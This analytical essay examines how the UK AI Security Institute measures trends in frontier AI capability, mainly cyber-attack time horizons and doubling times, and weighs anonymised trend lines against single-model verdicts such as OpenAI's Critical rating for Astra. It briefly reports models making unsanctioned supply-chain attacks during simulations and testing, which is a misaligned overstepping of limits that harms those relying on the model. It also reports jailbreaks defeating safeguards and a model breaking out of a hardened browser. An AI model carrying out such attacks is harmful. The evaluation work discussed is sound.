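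The new network controls mostly apply to the cyber ranges. AISI wrote in August that all its other evaluations already had fine-grained controls on network access. The agents in the 2025 transcripts, for example, could reach only approved websites. The time-horizon line is based on the narrow cyber suite, not the ranges, so tighter limits on internet access should have little effect on it.

The classifiers will probably stay off in these tests, because AISI's August list of changes does not include switching them back on. The pause could bring back the dating problem. If a company released a model in August or September and updated it before AISI resumed its highest-risk tests, AISI would test a later checkpoint than the one the public first received.

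### Which conditions bend the rate

As with elicitation, only a condition that affects early and late models differently bends the line.

| Condition | Same for early and late models? | Likely effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Mostly, as far as AISI says | Little |
| Later checkpoint plotted at first release | No, AISI reports it only for models from before 2025 | Too flat |
| Pre-release checkpoint | No, possible only once AISI existed | Slightly too flat |
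| Safeguards reduced | Unknown, but standard in cyber tests by mid-2026 | Too steep if mainly for late models |
| Giving up and failing to use tools | No, rare in the newest models reviewed | Too steep if better prompts would have fixed it |
| New controls on cyber ranges | No, only since autumn 2026 | None on the lines published in 2025 |

The lack of fine-tuning counts as a constant condition only if fine-tuning would have helped every model about equally. AISI has not published a test of that.

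Correcting the dates would shorten AISI's eight-month doubling time, but correcting for a decline in refusals would lengthen it. In the examples here, a 30% refusal rate at the start of the line has about twice the effect of the gap between the two versions of GPT-4. Eight months is therefore a safe upper bound on the doubling time only if the early models rarely refused, and AISI has not published their refusal rates.

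## What is lost when the models are not named

AISI could publish refusal rates, scaffolds and checkpoint dates without naming any model, so part of what readers lack has nothing to do with names. AISI left four kinds of information out of the Trends Report and gave reasons for two of them:

- The names of models and companies, because AISI wanted to show trends and not rank developers.
- The details and methods of high-risk tasks, to prevent misuse.
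- The scaffold, safeguards and checkpoint behind each point, with no reason given.
- The scores themselves, which are marks on charts without a table of numbers, again with no reason given.

An outsider could refit the curve from the scores and dates alone. With the models' names, they could also see which models the curve leaves out, and with the test conditions, they could check whether AISI tested early and late models the same way. To repeat a test, they would need the tasks themselves, which are the riskiest part to publish.

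METR has private tasks too, but it names its models and publishes its raw results and analysis code. When it changed its task suite, it posted the data for both versions, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). That let Nguyen and Fithian, Ge and colleagues, and Jonas Moss try other statistical models and curves on METR's results. Anyone doing the same with AISI's cyber line has to estimate the data points from the chart.

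### Colours, letters and names

AISI published its first test results in May 2024, for five publicly available frontier models it had tested that April. It called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), published the same day, noted that nobody outside the institute knew the models' names or whether it had tested the latest versions.

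AISI named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in its joint evaluations at the end of 2024. On 26 November 2025, three weeks before the Trends Report, it published findings about Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Until then, it had mostly named models when writing about one or a few and used colours or letters when comparing several.

Unlike the colours, the labels in the Trends Report start again with each chart. One chart compares the safeguards of Models A and B, and another gives the self-replication scores of Models A to E. A third uses Providers 1 and 2, and a fourth uses Providers A to F. Readers can't tell whether the model that an expert jailbroke in 10 minutes was also one of the five best at self-replication tests. AISI could have made this clear without naming any models by giving each one the same letter throughout.

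### The case for leaving names out

AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. At the Bletchley summit, a UK government conference on AI safety in November 2023, companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, as AISI recalled in February 2024. But a company that expects a government chart to put it behind a rival may offer less access. That would damage a trend line more than anonymity does, because the line would be wrong if it left out the leading model, but not if it only left out the name.

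Anonymity may also let AISI publish findings that it would otherwise keep private. One model's safeguards were broken in 10 minutes through a publicly known vulnerability, and naming the model would have shown attackers which one to try first. The UK government said in its press release that protection "still varies across companies" but did not say which companies had the weakest. AISI doesn't give security as its reason for withholding names, but for the safeguard charts, security is a better reason than avoiding rankings. Security matters less for the capability lines, because newer models have since overtaken most of the ones AISI tested.

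A ranking could also be unfair. AISI tested models under different kinds of access, so a named score might not describe the product that people can buy. AISI suspects that companies trailing the leaders may tune their models more heavily for popular benchmarks. A government ranking would give them another target, though AISI's private tasks would be harder to tune for.

### The case for naming them

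AISI's later work is some evidence that companies tolerate being named, even when the results are unflattering. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during AISI's own testing. It had also announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, a few weeks after publishing named results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The announcements don't show how much access each company gives, so some companies may have quietly reduced it.

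AISI could also avoid rankings without hiding every name. It could name only the models that raised the best-so-far line, or wait a year before naming any, when most of the commercial harm and much of the security risk would be gone. AISI came close to doing this for cyber in April 2026, when it published a chart of models going back to 2022 and named several of them.

Anonymity is also least effective against AI companies, the group it is supposed to restrain. Their engineers can work out which mark belongs to which model, and AISI has long shared findings with the companies. Ordinary readers are less likely to try.

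### Was the leading model on the line?

Without names, outsiders can't check AISI's statement that the models it tested represent the frontier. METR, by contrast, names some of the recent models it has not measured. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 alongside GPT-5.5, so readers could judge how much the gaps mattered.

All 12 models in a more recent AISI study, by McFadyen and colleagues, come from Anthropic or OpenAI, while METR has also measured models from Google and xAI, including Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. A list of model names would settle whether the Trends Report's cyber line has the same gap. If it did, the line would be wrong wherever a Google or xAI model had held the lead. There is no sign that it does, since one of the report's safeguard charts includes six providers and AISI expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind a week before publication.

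### Whose progress is it?

A best-so-far line can rise at a rate that matches no company's. Suppose company A's best model handles 8-minute tasks in January 2023, 16-minute tasks a year later and 32-minute tasks in January 2025, a doubling every 12 months. Company B starts at 4 minutes and doubles every six months, so it reaches 64 minutes by January 2025. The best-so-far line goes from 8 minutes to 64 in 24 months, or one doubling every eight months.

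The eight-month figure correctly describes how the best available ability changed, but it would be a poor guide to the following year because company B now leads and is doubling every six months. Without the models' names, a reader couldn't fit each company separately and would have to guess whether one company was speeding up or another had taken over.

### Rerunning a test

If AISI named the models it tested, an outsider who also knew the scaffold could try to reproduce a score on the SWE-bench chart, because those tasks are public. Outsiders still could not repeat most of AISI's tests, because the tasks are private, but they could run the same model on similar tasks and see whether it ranked in roughly the same place. Companies withdraw old models, so a name becomes less useful for these checks the longer AISI waits to publish it.

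### Training compute

AISI has itself related scores to training compute in its research on political persuasion. A chart in the Trends Report plots how far models shifted people's opinions against the compute used in the main stage of training, using Epoch AI's estimates where companies had not disclosed the figure. Larger models were more persuasive, but further training aimed at persuasion increased persuasiveness more than size did.

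Nobody outside AISI can work out how much of the rise in the cyber line came from bigger training runs and how much came from better methods. A forecaster would want to know, because the rise might slow if companies could no longer afford to scale up training, unless it came mainly from better methods.

Names would only partly solve this problem, because outsiders don't know how much training compute most of the leading models used. Costa audited the public record of AI progress up to 12 August 2026 and found training-compute estimates for 43 of 62 selected systems. Those 43 included all 35 open-weight systems, but none of the 35 had a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026.

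Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon. Costa warns against treating the missing values as random, because they depend on which companies disclose information and when. Seven systems not selected for this purpose can't show whether compute, algorithms or testing methods caused a rise. Naming the models in the Trends Report would help most with its older, better-documented models and hardly at all with the most recent ones.

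### What readers can work out from the charts

A reader can calculate a trend line's doubling time without knowing the models' names, by measuring their horizons and release dates from a chart. If the time axis covers four years and is 15 centimetres wide, each millimetre represents about 10 days, which is precise enough for a rough fit.

Readers can also identify some of the models from their release dates. In the PDF edition, the charts of software tasks, cyber difficulty levels, cyber time horizons and self-replication use different marks for reasoning models and other models. The self-replication chart also separates closed models from open-weight ones, and the cyber range chart has a row for each model. The legend for the biology and chemistry questions separates only the two subjects, so the date is the main clue to which model each result belongs to.

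The Trends Report places the first success on an expert-level cyber task in the second quarter of 2025 but doesn't name the model. AISI later said that no model could complete such tasks before April 2025. OpenAI released o3 that month, and o3 is the earliest model in McFadyen and colleagues' cyber data, so it is the most likely candidate. But OpenAI released o4-mini at the same time, so the date alone doesn't rule it out.

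Two closed models had passed 60% on the self-replication tests by the same quarter. Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025, and o3 are reasonable guesses for which models these were. Guessing is harder when companies release models close together. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b all came out in August 2025. A mark on the self-replication chart would distinguish gpt-oss-120b from the other two, but not GPT-5 from Claude Opus 4.1.

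Some of the names are easy to find. The Trends Report's comparison of open and closed models uses results from METR and Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes benchmark scores, and both name the models they test. Another chart plots resistance to attacks against scores on GPQA, a public test of science knowledge. Companies often publish their models' GPQA scores, so a reader could match some of the lettered providers to real companies.

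A reader who correctly guesses the product still doesn't know which checkpoint AISI tested, or whether the company had switched off the model's safeguards.

### Checking the old line against the names of 2026

McFadyen and colleagues list the names and release dates of the ten models in their data from AISI's narrow cyber suite. METR has published software time horizons for most of these models.

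| Model | Release date | Public software time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | November 2025 | Only for GPT-5.1 Codex Max |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | December 2025 | Only for GPT-5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Yes |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Yes |
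| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Yes, for an early version |

The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025, so only the first three could be on its charts. The April 2026 chart adds older named models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Opus 4. The two series therefore overlap on a few models, and only on cyber tasks. AISI has not published a comparable series with named models for its biology, chemistry or self-replication trend lines.

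The Trends Report and the chart that names its models broadly agree where they overlap. Their dates for the first expert-level success match. In the Trends Report, models first averaged above 20% on the easiest cyber tasks in the last quarter of 2022, and the chart starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo in November 2022.

The time horizons are also compatible. AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes for 80% reliability. Under METR's formula with a β of 1, that corresponds to 64 minutes at 50% reliability, close to the Trends Report's figure of over an hour in mid-2025. This is only a loose check, because AISI hasn't published β for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI has also since described the model as behind the frontier on cyber, so the Trends Report's figure probably came from another model.

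Readers can also spot a small inconsistency when models are named. AISI noted no exception to its usual ten runs per task for the Trends Report's cyber chart, but the April 2026 chart lists five runs per task for GPT-5. GPT-5's release date makes it likely that the model is on both charts. If it is, either AISI reran it or the earlier description was too broad.

In AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models, only eight of the 70 tasks kept for comparison with older results were at expert level. If the Trends Report used the same eight, a model that solved only one of them, once in ten attempts, would have averaged 1.25%. That would have been enough for AISI to report that a model had completed an expert-level task.

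The July study also gave a different figure for open-weight models. The Trends Report put them four to eight months behind closed models, using data from Artificial Analysis and METR. AISI's own cyber tests had shown a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Both ranges could be right, since Artificial Analysis's index measures general ability. But the Trends Report used other organisations' results even though AISI had run its own tests in 2025.

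The cyber ranges are harder to compare. The Trends Report describes an unnamed range with nine flags, short pieces of text that a model must find along the way. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses one range with 32 steps and another with seven. Readers can't tell whether the nine-flag range is one of these two, divided differently, or a third that AISI built.

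The study covers models released from August 2024 onwards, apparently starting with GPT-4o. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, so AISI seems to have used the date of a later checkpoint. The rule in the Trends Report would place the same model three months earlier. Readers can see this difference only because they know which model it is.

Even in 2026, AISI did not always name models. Its July post on test-time compute identified one example only as "one recent frontier model". When a model is named, readers still need its token budget to compare its horizon with another.

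### Do outside studies agree?

AISI's 4.2-month doubling time for METR's software tasks covers the leading models from o1-preview onwards, except Claude Mythos Preview. Including that model shortens the doubling time to four months. AISI notes that METR tested a slightly different selection of models.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested hacking skills with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder, it found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The endpoints roughly match the longer figure. The horizon rose from 30 seconds with GPT-2 to about three hours in 2026, an increase of about 360 times. That is 8.5 doublings in seven years, or one every 9.9 months.

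Together with AISI's estimates, these results form a fairly consistent pattern of shorter doubling times from later starting dates. The doubling time is 9.8 months counting from 2019 (Lyptus Research), eight from early 2023 (AISI), 5.7 from 2024 (Lyptus) and 4.7 from late 2024 (AISI). The estimates use different tasks and, in some cases, different reliability thresholds, so the steady fall is partly luck. But the Lyptus results make it unlikely that AISI's cyber line rose quickly only because of AISI's tasks, labels or human time estimates.

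AISI and outside studies agree less on the length of tasks that models can complete. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), based on work from June 2025 across five benchmarks, reported a doubling time of roughly five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models at the time. AISI's figure for about the same date was over an hour, which is at least ten times as long, or more than three doublings. Peters gave models a single attempt at each task, and the two studies also used different tasks and human time estimates. METR has likewise found similar growth rates but very different horizons across subjects. A horizon in minutes therefore depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it, and outside studies support AISI's growth rate better than its estimate of the horizon.

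These studies all use METR's method, so they support one another less than independent studies would. If the time a task takes people is a poor measure of how hard it is for AI, all of the doubling times could be wrong in the same direction. The combined benchmark index that Ho and colleagues built does not rely on human times, so its similar pace is useful extra evidence, although converting the index into doubling times uses METR's horizons.

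The studies also share many models. Eight of the ten models in AISI's named cyber data also appear on METR's page, which includes models closely related to the other two. Lyptus Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which are on both lists. Shared models help check whether those models improved, because any difference between two studies must come from the tests. They are less helpful for checking whether the models represent the whole frontier, because every study could have missed the same model. Nobody can count the overlap for the original cyber line, because AISI has not named its models.

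### How much of the evidence comes from METR

Costa's audit also measures how much public evidence about AI progress depends on a few sources. Costa counted 71 quantitative events, mostly benchmark results, of which 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme and only six came from peer-reviewed publications. The record includes 16 sources, but Costa calculates that it is about as diverse as one with 1.85 equal contributors.

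The 73.2% share describes only the sample Costa assembled. Costa chose systems partly to study the link between compute and capability, and METR's horizons were central to that plan, so the share would probably be lower in a broader survey. But the 52 results share tasks, procedures and curve-fitting choices, so they aren't 52 independent confirmations. Costa doesn't blame METR for this and credits its documentation with making the audit possible. Too few other long-running programmes test the same models to show how far one programme's methods affect its results.

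AISI has a programme of that kind, but its results are anonymous, so they can't enter a record like Costa's, which attaches every score to a named system. If AISI named 30 models and published one cyber horizon for each, METR's share of the events would fall from 73% to about 51%. The effective number of sources would rise from 1.85 to about 2.8, assuming AISI isn't already among the 16.

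## What a trend can establish that a verdict on one model cannot, and the reverse

Even if AISI named every model on its charts, nobody could use a trend line to decide whether a company should release a particular one. That decision takes a single-model verdict, a judgement that one model has or lacks a stated capability, or that it crosses a stated threshold. "GPT-5.5 can complete this simulated attack" and "this model can't do enough damage to need extra safeguards" are both verdicts. Testers can settle the first with one clean run, but the second is much harder to settle because the model might do damage in ways they didn't try.

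### AISI's findings and OpenAI's rulings

AISI has declined to give verdicts on safety almost since it began. It wrote in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) that its tests were not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It called itself a secondary check and said it was not responsible for companies' release decisions. That October, AISI said the science was too young for outside evaluators to certify models. It had started work on capability thresholds and eventually wanted to decide in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed each one. As of late October 2026, AISI's blog index lists no finished set of thresholds.

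AISI does report individual models' test results. In 2026 it named Claude Mythos Preview as the first model to complete its cyber range The Last Ones, which is a verdict on that model's capability, but only within one test.

The clearest rulings on thresholds come from companies. "Critical" is the top level for cyber security in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for classifying dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

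On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had rated at that level.

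OpenAI based the ruling on benchmarks and on tests with experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the training data had included some of the answers. It therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. The expert tests are more direct evidence about the threshold because they involved hardened software and new flaws.

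OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests and judged the result, as is normal in the industry. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, each member has its own framework and decides whether its models have crossed a threshold. An outside check is therefore valuable. AISI provided one on 1 December, when it reported that its own tests supported OpenAI's Critical rating, though it was still applying OpenAI's threshold.

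### Why one success counts for more than ten failures

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that it didn't succeed with the tools, tokens, prompts and number of attempts it had.

The number of attempts alone leaves a lot of room. Suppose a model fails a task ten times out of ten, and let p be its true success rate with that set-up. The chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5% and solve:

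(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

At 95% confidence, ten straight failures allow a true success rate of up to about 26%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. A cyber range attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85. At that price, the 59 runs would cost about $5,000 and the 299 runs about $25,000. A government institute can pay that for one task and one model, but not for everything it tests.

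More attempts don't help if the set-up is wrong. All 299 runs could fail because the token budget was too small, and the calculation would still give a success rate below 1%. That estimate would hold only for that budget, and the model could succeed more often with a larger one.

AISI's latest results include a failure of this uncertain kind. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI allowed that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

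The table shows AISI's published successes on cyber ranges in 2026, with the interval of true success rates that fits each result. The intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the 26% limit above allows 5% at one end.

| Model | Range | Solved | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
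| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

All five results show that the model could solve the range, but they are much weaker evidence of which model is better. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. Digital Watch first reported two successes in ten for GPT-5.5 on that range, and AISI later reported three, which raised the measured rate by half but didn't change the verdict that GPT-5.5 could solve it.

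Negative findings go out of date quickly. When AISI first reported on GPT-5.5, no model had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Within about a month, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed it.

A success can mislead too. The model may have cheated or seen the answer in training, or the testers may have made the task easier by accident. In Zero Energy, a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, so they began almost as if they had already broken in. The range also had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. Thesis9 reports that AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version. The current result shows that Astra can take over a hardened network when it starts with a foothold and nobody responds, but not that it can break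 into a hardened company.

Because failures prove so little, a verdict that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs an argument that the testers tried hard enough. In November 2024, AISI published a template for making this argument about a model's inability to carry out cyber attacks. OpenAI took a different approach in its August statement. It paused some internal work on Astra once it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, without waiting until it could show that the model had reached it.

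### What a line through many models adds

A verdict on one model doesn't show how fast capabilities are changing. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.5, it would know that a model could complete The Last Ones in spring 2026, but not whether models had been close for two years or had got there in two months. Measuring a rate requires several models, tested in comparable ways, at known dates. The number of models needed depends on how noisy the scores are.

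Suppose the true doubling time is 4.7 months, a new leading model comes out every two months, and each measured horizon is typically off by half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. After eight models, the testers could estimate the doubling time at between about 3.4 and 7.4 months. After four, the plausible range would run from no growth to a doubling every 2.3 months. This is why AISI could not tell in May whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had started a new trend. Two models can show that something unusual has happened, but it takes most of a year of releases to show that the pace has changed.

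AISI has tested more than 30 models, but a fit to the frontier uses only the leading ones. AISI says its horizon estimates rest on a small number of models, with even fewer from the early period. Splitting them at late 2024 to look for acceleration leaves fewer still on each side. Only a trend can show acceleration, but with so few models, it can do so only some time after the acceleration begins.

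A trend line can also give warning of a threshold before any model reaches it. The time left is the number of doublings remaining multiplied by the doubling time. In July 2026, AISI put the 80% horizon of the leading models at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task. A government worried about models that could do 16-hour tasks would then have three doublings left, which would take 14 months at 4.7 months each or 24 months at eight. With 50 million tokens, AISI's estimate was 14 hours, which would leave less than a month at the faster rate.

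The calculation also needs a threshold in the same units as the line, and the thresholds that matter are usually in different ones. OpenAI's Critical level concerns hardened real-world systems, while AISI's cyber line is measured in hours of human work on self-contained exercises. Extending that line from just over an hour in mid-2025, at eight months per doubling, gives about three and a half hours by September 2026, but nobody could have inferred the ruling on Astra from that figure. AISI accepts that its evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

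Pass-or-fail tests give even less warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved Zero Energy, and a model that OpenAI was already assessing in August solved it every time, so a chart of completed runs jumps from zero to 100%. AISI argued in an October 2024 post that testers should know how close a model is to a threshold even when it falls short, and suggested giving partial credit or splitting hard tasks into steps. AISI charts the average number of steps each model completes on The Last Ones, so a test of a single model can give some warning if the testers score it this way.

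A trend depends less on any one result than a verdict on one model does. AISI's 4.7-month estimate barely moved when it left out any single model, whereas a verdict on GPT-5.5 would be invalid if those runs were flawed. But the models on a trend line aren't independent, because most of the leading ones come from a few companies that build each release on the last. The current level, at the end of the line, still depends entirely on one model.

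### What a company can do with a verdict

A developer can act on a verdict about one model by putting safeguards on that model, which it cannot do with a trend line. OpenAI's verdict on Astra let it delay parts of the model's development and limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers riskier.

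OpenAI expects these safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people who defend networks. That is one reason to want a verdict on the right model. If a company restricted every new model because the trend was steep, it would hinder defenders even when a model couldn't do much harm. But if it waited for a model to fall exactly on the line before acting, it would miss one that jumped ahead.

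With a verdict on one model, readers also know which company has to act. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. It attributed the difference mostly to how much effort companies put into defences and which systems they chose to protect, so the companies behind the weak systems could fix them. Readers of the Trends Report can't tell which companies these are, although AISI says it works with developers privately.

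Best-so-far lines also don't show how far apart models are. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, four named models had average scores on expert-level cyber tasks of 71.4% (GPT-5.5), 68.6% (Mythos Preview), 52.4% (GPT-5.4) and 48.6% (Claude Opus 4.7), according to Digital Watch. The line would show only the 71.4%. Someone who relied on it to decide on safeguards for Claude Opus 4.7 would overestimate that model's score by nearly 23 points.

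Small gaps between models mean little even when the models are named. AISI's April figure for Mythos Preview on expert tasks was 73%, which differs from the model's score in the comparison with GPT-5.5 by more than the 2.8 points that separated the two models. AISI may have used a different set of tasks.

### Reading one as the other

A trend line can rise even when newer models are worse at some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. Suppose a successor improves on 50 tasks in a set of 100, gets worse on 20 and stays level on 30. Its average will probably rise, and so will the line. But if the task that matters for a threshold is among the 20, the older model is the more dangerous one, and a company that restricted only its newest model would leave the older one unrestricted.

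Some of those losses are probably luck. If two models each had a 50% chance of succeeding at a task and attempted it ten times, the second would score lower than the first about 41% of the time. AISI had not published the full analysis when it gave the figure in July, so it's unclear how much of the 10% to 30% would remain with more attempts. But a company would need to test the newer model on the particular task before treating the older one as superseded.

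A trend in one property also may not carry over to another. AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on GPQA, the public science test, and how often attacks on them succeeded. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (an R² of 0.097). This is despite the reasonable guess that more capable models are harder to misuse because they should be better at recognising harmful requests.

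The opposite mistake is to draw a trend through two models, such as the two whose biological safeguards AISI compared in the Trends Report. An expert broke Model A's safeguards in 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break Model B's. AISI accurately described this as about 40 times more expert effort for one model than for the other.

The UK government's press release presented the result as a finding about AI in general, saying that the time needed had gone from minutes to several hours "between model generations", "a roughly 40-fold improvement". If that were a trend, the time needed would have doubled about every five weeks. Another six months would take it to 280 hours, and a year would take it to 11,200 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. That is implausible, and the press release didn't claim it, but "between model generations" could lead readers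 to expect a similar improvement next time.

The comparison can't show that the passage of time caused the difference between Models A and B. AISI also reports that two recent models from different providers took very different amounts of expert time to break in the same category, so A and B may differ mainly because different companies made them. The measure also depends on the attacker. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A model that took an expert seven hours to break in 2025 might take much less time with a tool like that, even if the model hadn't changed.

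AISI's milestone for expert-level cyber tasks is a finding about one model, although it appears on a trend chart. "In 2025, we tested the first model that could" complete such a task means that one model succeeded at least once. This is among the most secure claims in the Trends Report, and it would remain true if every later model failed. It is very weak evidence of pace, because the date depends on when AISI had a suitable task and on whether an earlier model would have succeeded with more attempts. The press release also made the level less clear by describing an expert task as requiring "up to 10 years of experience", when AISI's definition starts at ten.

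### Should governments plan on the trend?

AISI says its Trends Report is not a forecast, but wrote in it that the trend may plausibly lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks) in the coming years. The UK government intends to use the findings to inform policy and help companies make deployment decisions.

In February 2024, in its first months, AISI reported that accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, and forecast from this trend that future models would probably be substantially more capable. The later biology results show that the direction was right, but the size of the predicted gain depended on the curve fitted to the scores. A straight line through the two scores gives 115% by 2025, which is impossible, while an S-curve gives about 98%.

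The best argument for planning on the trend is that nobody can avoid forecasting. A government that ignores the trend and prepares for today's models is forecasting no progress, and that forecast has been less accurate than any of the exponentials. AISI's errors in 2026 have all underestimated progress. It cut its estimated doubling time for cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7, and the next two models exceeded the new trend as well.

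Waiting for a verdict would also leave too little time. OpenAI first said on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and confirmed it 25 days later, when it also said it would release the model soon. A hospital or a bank can't rebuild its security in 25 days. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* similarly argues that recent capabilities "should not have come as a surprise" to anyone who had watched the overall trend. The Forum's members build the models and have an interest in saying that the warning was adequate, but the point holds for the general direction of the trend.

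Many decisions don't need a precise rate either. A model that can do one-hour tasks today would reach four hours in two years if the horizon doubled every 12 months, eight hours if it doubled every eight months, and about 34 hours if it doubled every 4.7 months. Any of these would justify patching systems faster now. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). That warning depends on progress being fast, but it would still hold if the estimated doubling time were wrong by several months. In December, the NCSC likewise told organisations that AI progress changes their "risk calculus", advice that doesn't depend on a date.

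The best argument against relying on the trend is that it measures the wrong thing for policy and that even AISI, which produced it, can't predict from it. In the Trends Report, AISI wrote that models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages. Four months later, Mythos Preview completed one with 32 steps. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had all the private data and was still surprised, so an official with only the published chart has little chance of correctly predicting when models will reach a given capability.

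The tests may also be too unlike real attacks. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, told Axios for *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that current tests cover "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals" and are very far from measuring danger in a real environment. Slater's company sells attack simulations, so it gains if people distrust benchmarks. But AISI says much the same about defended networks, and there is no known way to convert a doubling in exercise length into a number of successful attacks. Policy on attacks also depends on who has access to the models and what safeguards are on, and the capability trend lines include neither.

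Open-weight models show how a forecast from the trend can go wrong. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. That gap came from models released before the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that it was "not predictive" of whether open models would repeat them. Adding the gap to Mythos Preview's April release date would therefore not reliably predict when an open model will match its cyber ability, with safeguards that anyone could remove. That calculation gives a date between August and November.

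I think the argument for planning on the trend is stronger for preparations that are useful at any plausible pace, such as patching and building harder tests. It is weak for anything that needs a date, such as a licensing rule that takes effect when models are expected to reach a threshold. A verdict on a model should trigger those measures instead. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards in 2026. AISI could publish each forecast with a date and a range so that outsiders could check how often it was right.

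AISI's 2024 testing plan already combines the two approaches by using earlier models' results to decide how thoroughly to test a new one. New models first get light, automated tests that take days. If the results show a relevant increase over the previous best, AISI spends one or two weeks on tests that include manual work by staff. The most worrying findings then lead to several weeks of testing with outside experts or human trials. The plan's weak point, which AISI listed as an open question, is a false negative in the light tests. A model that fails them because it was given too few tokens would never reach the stage where someone tries hard to make it succeed.
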